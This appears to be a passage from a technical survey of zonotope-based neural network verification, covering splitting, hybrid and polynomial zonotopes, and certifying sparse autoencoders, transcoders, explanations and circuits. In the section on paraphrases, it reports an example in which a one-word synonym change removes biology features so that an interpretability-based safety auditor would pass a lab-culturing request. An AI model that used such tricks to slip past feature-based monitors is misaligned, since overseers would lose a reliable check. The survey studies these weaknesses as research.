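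Constraints raised the number of ACAS Xu proofs without splitting from 4 to 42, but running time increased about fivefold. When combined with splitting, constraints saved time overall on ACAS Xu but not on a small network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. On that network, they reduced the number of boxes for the hardest of four properties from 10,113 to 2,967, but each analysis took about five times as long, and the total time for all four properties rose from 95 to 140 seconds.

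For Sigmoid, tangents can serve as constraints. On [-3, 3], any tangent that touches the curve at x = 1.264 or further to the right lies above the whole curve. The tangent at x = 2 gives

y ≤ 0.1050x + 0.6708.

Adding this constraint for both neurons in the two-neuron network reduces the upper bound on y1 + y2 from 1.7860 to the exact value, 1.7616. The error bands still come from the chord, so the bound on y1 - y2 stays at least as tight as before. A program could add several tangents to each neuron and use the multipliers to select the useful ones for each property. Lemesle and colleagues describe constraints only for ReLU, but say they are working on better handling of other nonlinear functions.

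### Splitting neurons

When PyRAT splits a ReLU neuron by the sign of its input, ReLU is a straight line in each case, so it needs no error band. PyRAT records the assumed sign as a constraint on the noise symbols.

Splitting one neuron can restrict many inputs at once, which makes this method better suited to images. It raised the number of CIFAR-100 proofs from 8 to 32. On ACAS Xu it did much worse than splitting inputs, with 83 proofs instead of 138, because those networks have only five inputs and far more neurons to split.

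For ReLU networks, splitting neurons is *complete*, meaning that given unlimited time it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. This is because no error bands are left once every neuron has a fixed sign.

Sigmoid has no straight pieces, so splitting narrows its error band without removing it. With the chord, the half-widths are:

| input interval | half-width |
|---|---|
| [-3, 3] | 0.0913 |
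| [0, 3] | 0.0457 |
| [0, 1.5] | 0.0103 |
| [1.5, 3] | 0.0098 |

The first cut, at 0, only halves the error. On either side of 0 the curve bends in one direction, so each further cut reduces the error to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

Enough splitting will prove a property of a sigmoid network if the property holds with some margin. If the output exactly reaches the limit, the remaining error may prevent a proof no matter how often the program splits.

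α,β-CROWN can split neurons with general nonlinear functions, using a method called GenBaB. PyRAT splits only ReLU neurons, and Lemesle and colleagues want to extend this to other functions. They also attribute much of PyRAT's gap to α,β-CROWN on large inputs to its methods for splitting ReLUs. In the 2024 competition, PyRAT ran out of time on about 500 more problems than α,β-CROWN, and about 400 of those properties were true.

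### Exact sets with binary symbols

A *hybrid zonotope* adds noise symbols that can only be -1 or 1. Each combination of their values selects one constrained zonotope, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these constrained zonotopes. One binary symbol can record whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, so a hybrid zonotope represents a ReLU network exactly, apart from rounding.

For a layer of d ReLU neurons, PyRAT's encoding adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints. The size of the description grows linearly with the number of neurons, but each binary symbol doubles the number of possible combinations of binary values. Checking a property then means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be integers.

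Hybrid zonotopes proved all four properties of the 75-neuron mooring-line network in 6.3 seconds, while the fastest splitting methods took about 95 seconds. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons, the solver usually ran out of time, and hybrid zonotopes proved only 22 properties. On CIFAR-100, they timed out on every property.

The representation can't be exact for Sigmoid because a finite number of flat-sided pieces can't match a curve. A binary symbol could still switch between separate error bands for [-3, 0] and [0, 3], each with half-width 0.0457. This would have the same effect as splitting the neuron, except that the solver would handle the cases.

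### Curved sets

Another remedy is to replace the straight line with a parabola. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* does this and adds an error term to enclose each neuron's output. The result is a *polynomial zonotope*, whose expressions can contain squares and products of noise symbols, so it can be curved and non-convex.

For ReLU on an interval that crosses 0, the paper gives the parabola

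g(x) = u(x - l)² / (u - l)²,

which starts flat at (l, 0) and ends at (u, u). For x = ε1, this leads to

y = 0.125 + 0.5ε1 + 0.25ε1² + 0.125ε2.

The coefficient of the error symbol is 0.125, half that of the best straight line. The advantage is smaller on lopsided intervals such as [-1, 3], where the coefficient is 0.260, compared with 0.375 for the line.

For Sigmoid, the benefit depends even more on the interval. On [-1, 3], the parabola that meets the curve at x = -0.732, 1 and 2.732 has a half-width of 0.023, compared with 0.062 for the best line. On [-3, 3], no parabola improves on the best line. Rotating a parabola by half a turn around the curve's centre, (0, 1/2), gives another parabola with the same largest error. Averaging the two cancels the x² term and leaves a straight line whose largest error is no greater. Improving on the best line over intervals symmetric about 0 requires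 a cubic term.

The choice of parabola also matters. One option in the paper is a second-order Taylor expansion, which matches the curve's height, slope and curvature at the middle of the interval. On [-3, 3], this is just the tangent at 0, and its half-width is 0.297, more than four times that of the best line. In the paper's tests on Sigmoid and Tanh, fitting the parabola to ten sample points usually worked better than the Taylor expansion.

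Squaring an affine form with 100 noise symbols produces 5,050 squares and products, and the next layer squares the result again. The program therefore has to simplify the set repeatedly, or go back to straight-line approximations in some layers. Polynomial zonotopes are mainly used to analyse small networks that control physical systems. A convex enclosure is often too loose there, because both the network and the system can bend the set of possible states.

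### What the parallel lines cost

Backward methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly also bound each activation function with two straight lines, but the lines may have different slopes. To find an upper bound on an output, they replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. They work back through the layers until the bound depends only on the inputs.

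If the two lines bounding each neuron are parallel, the backward method and the zonotope give the same bounds, provided they use the same lines and input intervals. Suppose a neuron lies within δ of the line αx + c and has weight w in the output. It contributes w(αx + c) + |w|δ to the output's upper bound under either method. This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, who found DeepZ as precise as the backward method Fast-Lin on a ReLU network with 610 neurons.

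Allowing the upper and lower lines to have different slopes can give ReLU a much smaller enclosure. On [-1, 3], the zonotope's parallelogram has area 3. Keeping its upper edge and using y = x as the lower line reduces the area to 2. The saving grows as the interval becomes more lopsided around zero, up to a factor of two, but disappears if the interval is symmetric.

For sigmoid, letting the two bounding lines have different slopes reduces the area between them very little. On [-3, 3], the two lines that enclose the smallest area are the parallel edges of the minimax band. On [-1, 3], the best pair is the chord below and the tangent at x = 1 above. The area between them is 0.481, about 3% less than the 0.495 of the best parallel band.

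A bigger advantage of separate lines is that they can be adjusted to each property. α-CROWN, the slope-optimising version of CROWN, does this with gradient ascent, and the shifting-based method mentioned earlier does the same for general activation functions. A standard zonotope must fix one slope per neuron before the analysis reaches the output. Other slopes can be tried afterwards, but each neuron's upper and lower lines must still share one. Tangent constraints partly remove this restriction.

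Better lines alone, however, were not enough on the hardest image benchmarks. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, also proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties in 2026. It ran without a graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on some of them.

The zonotope's lines are less flexible, but it needs only one forward pass. Each layer's input intervals are available as soon as the analysis reaches that layer, whereas CROWN normally starts a new backward pass for every layer to find them. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, even though it accounted for rounding errors and Fast-Lin did not. The output zonotope also describes all the outputs jointly, so a program can pass it to another network or to a model of a physical system. Lemesle and colleagues attribute PyRAT's strength on problems with few inputs to the small amount of computation zonotopes need,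 which makes it practical to analyse thousands of boxes.

### Training networks to have small output sets

Training a network differently can make it much easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the output for each example. Koller and colleagues instead send a whole set of perturbed inputs through the network at each step, then adjust the weights according to the position and size of the output zonotope. The position determines accuracy, while a smaller size makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

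Earlier methods compute a single gradient, the direction in which to change the output, for each example:

- Interval bound propagation takes the gradient at the worst output allowed by interval arithmetic.
- DiffAI uses a zonotope to find a tighter worst case, but then discards the rest of the set.
- SABR considers only a smaller region of inputs, which avoids some of the excess caution that loose bounds cause. Verifying its networks afterwards relies on splitting, which can take exponential time.

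Koller and colleagues instead compute a *gradient set*, with a separate gradient for each possible output. Choosing gradients that point towards the centre of the zonotope shrinks it directly.

For this to work, the program must know how each error band responds to a change in the weights. Take a Sigmoid neuron with the input interval [-r, r] and the chord slope a. When r changes, the slope changes at the rate

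(σ'(r) - a) / r,

which is -0.0352 at r = 3. The extreme points move as well, but this has no first-order effect on the error. The half-width therefore changes by -x+ times the change in slope, where x+ is 1.482. This gives a rate of 0.0522.

The true output range extends 0.4526 to either side of 1/2, and this distance changes at the rate σ'(3) = 0.0452. The zonotope's radius is the sum of that distance and the error band's half-width, and it changes at a rate of 0.0974. More than half of the benefit of a slightly shorter input interval therefore comes from the narrower error band. Training based only on the network's actual outputs does not account for this part, which may be one reason networks trained on adversarial examples can resist attacks and still be hard to verify.

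Koller and colleagues found that set-based training performed competitively with other robust training methods. Fast algorithms that never split the problem could verify the resulting networks.

Training for verification can also work on larger images. Lemesle and colleagues report networks, trained with a related method based on bounds, that were 95% accurate on images of 224 by 224 pixels. PyRAT proved the networks robust to small perturbations on more than 90% of the test images.

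On harder tasks, networks trained to be provably robust still lose a lot of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent CIFAR-10 networks trained with a combination of interval bounds and adversarial training. α,β-CROWN checked the networks on 10,000 images, spending up to 1,000 seconds on each image. A network trained for ε = 2/255, about 0.008, classified 83.5% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, about 0.031, classified 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

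## Testing interpretations of language models

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers rarely interpret neurons directly. Instead, they train a second, more readable network to imitate one part of the model, and they interpret that network. How well the interpretation describes the model depends on how closely the two networks match. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff used zonotopes to bound how much the two networks can differ over whole sets of inputs.

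### Stand-in networks and their features

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, keeps 768 numbers per token. Each of its 12 blocks updates these numbers twice. First an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Attention weights show which tokens a layer draws on, but the MLP's neurons are hard to interpret.

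Two kinds of stand-in are common:

- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) receives the residual stream h and tries to reproduce it, so SAE(h) ≈ h.
- A *transcoder* (TC) receives the MLP's input and tries to reproduce the MLP's output, so TC(h) ≈ MLP(h).

Both have the form

W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the 768 numbers into many more (24,576 for GPT-2), and applying the activation function φ to these gives the *features*. The decoder matrix W_dec turns the features back into 768 numbers. Training keeps most features at 0 for any given token. The transcoder loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) has a setting that trades this sparsity against accuracy. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits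 Thread, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and traces how the features affect one another.

Developers usually test a stand-in by measuring its average error on ordinary text. A low average doesn't rule out a large error on inputs outside the sample. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that small input changes could alter SAE interpretations in several open models. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread note that a stand-in with low error can still compute its outputs differently from the model, and may then behave differently on unusual inputs.

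Statistical bounds can strengthen such tests. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses held-out data to bound a model's expected loss from measurements made with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. The bound is informative for models as large as Llama-3-8B, but it applies to the average loss, so it cannot rule out a high loss on a single input.

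### How far paraphrases can move the features

Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and from each picked a word with many dictionary senses. They paraphrased only the words before it, because later words cannot affect the model's activations at that position. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym. A stronger one replaced every earlier content word, and in the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence.

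For each sentence and layer, they recorded the activations of all the paraphrases and took the smallest box that contained them. Then they searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence. They measured the overlap between the two lists of features with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

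The search gave these overlaps, averaged over the layers of each model:

| model | stand-in | one synonym | all synonyms | rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
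| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the overlap fell to 0.05 after rephrasing, which corresponds to about 2 shared features out of 20.

These numbers describe points in the box, and most such points are not the activations of any real sentence. The paper's opening example has the same weakness. The paper reports that changing "someone" to "somebody" in the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" stops the features from pointing to biology, so a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through. According to the appendix, however, the attack searched the set around the paraphrases' activations and found a point where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight.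 This doesn't show that the sentence with "somebody" has that effect.

### The property to prove

Stable features alone would not make a stand-in trustworthy. A network that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the stand-in to match the model everywhere in the box. They call the largest permitted difference δ, but since δ is already the half-width of an error band, it is γ here. For every h in the box, each coordinate of

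h - SAE(h) or MLP(h) - TC(h)

must lie between -γ and γ.

A *difference network* is used to check whether a stand-in matches part of the model. It sends the same input through both and subtracts their outputs. As in any comparison of two networks, the shared input symbols can cancel, but the error symbols do not.

Even a perfect stand-in can therefore look inaccurate. Suppose the residual stream is a single number h in [-1, 1], and an SAE has two ReLU features, ReLU(h) and ReLU(-h). Its decoder subtracts the second from the first, which gives exactly h. But the analysis encloses the two ReLUs separately, which adds an error of up to 0.5, as in PyRAT's older formula for max pooling, so the smallest γ it can prove is 0.5. If h lies in [0.2, 1] instead, neither feature's input interval crosses 0, and the analysis proves γ = 0.

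The differential zonotopes of Teuber and colleagues are hard to use here because they compare corresponding neurons. A transcoder has its own features, usually many more than the MLP has neurons, so there is no obvious way to pair features with neurons.

### The algorithm

Let the box have centre c and a vector r of radii, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. For a transcoder, the algorithm takes five steps:

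1. Compute every feature's input interval. Its centre is the feature's entry in W_enc c + b_enc, and its radius is the feature's entry in |W_enc| r, where the bars mean that every weight is replaced by its absolute value.
2. Enclose φ on each interval, which gives a slope, a constant t and a half-width δ for every feature.
3. Put the slopes in a diagonal matrix S and multiply out M = W_dec S W_enc. The transcoder's output is then Mh plus a constant vector, with an error of at most |W_dec| δ in each coordinate.
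4. Send the box through the MLP as an ordinary zonotope, and write the result in the same form, with a matrix M' in place of M.
5. Subtract the two enclosures. The difference is (M' - M)h plus a constant vector, and the two error limits add up.

The largest absolute value that any coordinate of this difference can take is a proven value of γ. For an SAE, the model's branch is h, so M' is the identity matrix and all the error comes from the SAE's features.

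Step 3 avoids building a zonotope with 24,576 rows. Decoding that zonotope as a full matrix would take about 478 billion multiplications for GPT-2, while computing M takes 14.5 billion. Time and memory fall by a factor of roughly the number of features divided by the width of the residual stream, which is 32 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama's SAE, which has 131,072 features. A program that exploits the diagonal block of new noise symbols would save about as much.

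Merging the features' error symbols into one limit per output costs nothing here, because no later layer combines the outputs.

Step 1 is exact only if the input is a box. For a general zonotope, step 1 would ignore the links between coordinates and return a wider interval than necessary. Computing the exact interval would require multiplying W_enc by the whole generator matrix, which would create the large matrix that the method is meant to avoid.

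### Features that compete with each other

The SAEs for Llama and Qwen use TopK, which keeps the 32 largest features and sets the rest to 0. Whether TopK keeps a feature depends on all the others, so it is not enough to bound each feature separately. Ladner and Althoff compare each feature's interval with the range of possible cut-offs, which runs from the 32nd-largest lower bound to the 32nd-largest upper bound. TopK always keeps features whose intervals lie entirely above this range and sets those entirely below it to 0.

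The remaining features are undecided. If 10 features always survive, exactly 22 of the undecided ones also survive. For each output coordinate, the program adds up the 22 largest contributions that undecided features could make and, separately, the 22 smallest. This is sound, but it discards information about how those features depend on the input.

The medians for layer 1 of Llama's SAE show how this affects the bounds. The true worst-case difference lies between the largest difference an attack found and the proved upper limit.

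| change to the sentence | undecided features | found by attack | proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| all synonyms | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| rephrased | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

After rephrasing, almost all of the 131,072 features are undecided, and the proved limit is ten times the difference the attack found. The bounds for Gemma's stand-ins are also loose, because the jump in JumpReLU forces a wide error band.

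### What the bounds showed

For layer 1 of GPT-2's SAE, the proved limit was below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing caused in the residual stream. The limit grew in later layers, and loose bounds cannot fully explain this because the difference found by attacks grew too. Errors that accumulate with depth cannot fully explain it either, because Ladner and Althoff start each layer from a new box of recorded activations. They conclude that the stand-ins match later layers less well. But γ is an absolute difference, so part of the growth could come from larger activations.

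The looseness of the bounds also matters. At layer 6, an average of 74 SAE features were active for the original sentence, but 8,433 could be active somewhere in the box. More than 8,300 features therefore had input intervals that crossed 0, and each added an error term.

The set-based method of Koller and colleagues penalises large output zonotopes. Retraining the SAE with this method cut the proved limit at layer 6 by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Adversarial training helped less, especially in later layers.

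Even the improved limit had a median of 50.5 in one set of runs, while the median radius of the boxes was 0.69. A constant guess at the centre of a box with that radius would be within 0.69 of every activation in it, so the proof does not show that the SAE reproduces the activations better than a constant would.

A test with the same radius for every sentence also shows when the retraining helps. The numbers are median proved limits at layer 6:

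| radius | original SAE | adversarial training | set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

At the smallest radius, both kinds of retraining made the limit almost three times as large. This suggests that the retrained SAEs fit the original activations less closely, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The figures for radius 0.5 are coarse because the search for a provable limit started at 100 and doubled the value after each failure.

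The input intervals from step 1 can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. One of the original top 20 is certain to stay if fewer than 20 other features can reach the lower end of its interval. Only 2 or 3 of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining. The test treats the intervals as independent, so it may miss other features that always stay. Subtracting one feature's affine form from another's would preserve their shared noise symbols and could prove that more features stay. Comparing the 20 features with all the others this way would take about 400 million multiplications, far fewer than computing M.

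Some changes in the features may also be correct. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model responds differently to a paraphrase, an accurate stand-in should show different features.

### From single layers to a whole model

These proofs cover one layer at a time, and each starts from a box around recorded activations. A paraphrase outside the sample may produce activations outside the box. Sending the initial set of word encodings through every attention layer and MLP would avoid this problem, but the bounds soon become too loose to be useful.

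Ladner and Althoff propose a chain of local proofs instead. A verifier would show that each block's output set lies inside the next block's input box, and that each stand-in matches the model on its own box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Even for the SAE with set-based training, enlarging the box radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median limit from 94.6 to 18,102. Other options are to spend more time computing tighter bounds or to retrain the model to shrink its output sets.

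A complete chain would still prove only that the outputs are close. The two-feature SAE above reproduces h perfectly, but its split into positive and negative parts need not correspond to anything in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for such correspondences in 13 public transcoders. In late layers, a substantial share of the active features closely matched individual MLP neurons. The other features had no stable counterpart in the MLP and varied more between training runs. A stand-in can also match the model's outputs well but lack a separate feature for something an auditor needs to see.

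### Explanations with a proof

Verification can also test explanations that involve no stand-in, such as that an image classifier's decision might depend on only some of the pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of pixels a *sufficient explanation* if fixing them guarantees the same label however the other pixels vary within a given radius. The explanation is *minimal* if removing any one pixel from the set breaks this guarantee.

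The basic search starts with every pixel fixed. It frees one pixel at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel stays free. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the search runs the verifier 784 times.

To speed up the proofs, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons with similar outputs, such as Sigmoid neurons whose values all lie close to 1. They add the resulting uncertainty to the next layer's constants. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, the program restores some of the neurons and tries again.

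This work relies on zonotope tools. Bassan and colleagues use CORA as their verifier, and the merging method comes from Ladner and Althoff's *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023), which demonstrated it with zonotopes. On a Sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, Ladner and Althoff verified all 100 test images at radius 0.005 with 42% of the neurons left. With more aggressive merging, which left 24%, they verified only 69.

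The explanation experiments used Sigmoid networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and a ReLU network for CIFAR-10. Merging cut the average time per image by 36% to 56%:

| images | without merging | with merging | sufficient explanations from Anchors | from SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 208 s | 122 s | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% | 0% |
| traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% | 6% |

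Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, test explanations on samples. Most of their explanations failed the stricter test, while the verified explanations are sufficient by construction.

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the chosen radius. On MNIST, the average was 59 pixels at radius 0.007 and 219 at 0.012. If the network is robust to changes in all the pixels at once, the minimal explanation is empty. Loose bounds also weaken the claim of minimality, since the verifier may keep a pixel only because it could not prove the pixel unnecessary.

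Bassan and colleagues tried one language task, a small classifier of medical queries. The test varied a numerical encoding of each sentence rather than its words. Merging saved little time because the network has few nonlinear neurons.

### Circuits with a proof

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test this, they replace the activations outside the circuit with fixed values (*patching*) and check whether the output stays nearly the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) express this similarity of outputs as a property that a verifier can prove for every input in a region. They place the full network and a patched copy side by side, give both the same input, and bound the difference between their outputs.

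They use α,β-CROWN as their verifier, not zonotope bounds, and all their networks process images. A zonotope tool could check the same combined network, and differential zonotopes may suit it well because the circuit and the network share weights. Teuber and colleagues measured a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN on pruned networks that classify particle jets.

The search for a circuit removes components one by one, as long as the rest still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests sampled inputs with one that requires a proof:

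| images | sampled circuits that hold across the region | size, sampled | size, proved | time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sizes are given in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others. All the proved circuits hold across the region, because the search accepts a removal only with a proof. This takes only one to three extra components on average, which is the more informative result. Sampling takes less than a second, though.

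A circuit may also work when the activations outside it are patched with 0 but fail when they take other realistic values. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove that a circuit works for all the values that the outside components can take as the input varies within a region. Of the circuits found with zeros or average values, only 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the data.

Removing components one at a time does not always find the smallest circuit. Suppose a network combines several binary signals with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the correct output is x2, the signals x2, x1 and x1 form a valid circuit because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any single signal breaks this circuit, but removing both copies of x1 leaves a smaller valid one.

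Hadad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the patching values, requiring both kinds of proof ensures that adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. The simple search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses "certified" in another sense, guaranteeing that a limited number of edits to the example data will not change the discovered circuit. Its method repeats the search on random subsets of the examples and needs no bounds on activations. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods, including that of Hadad and colleagues, still work only on small models.
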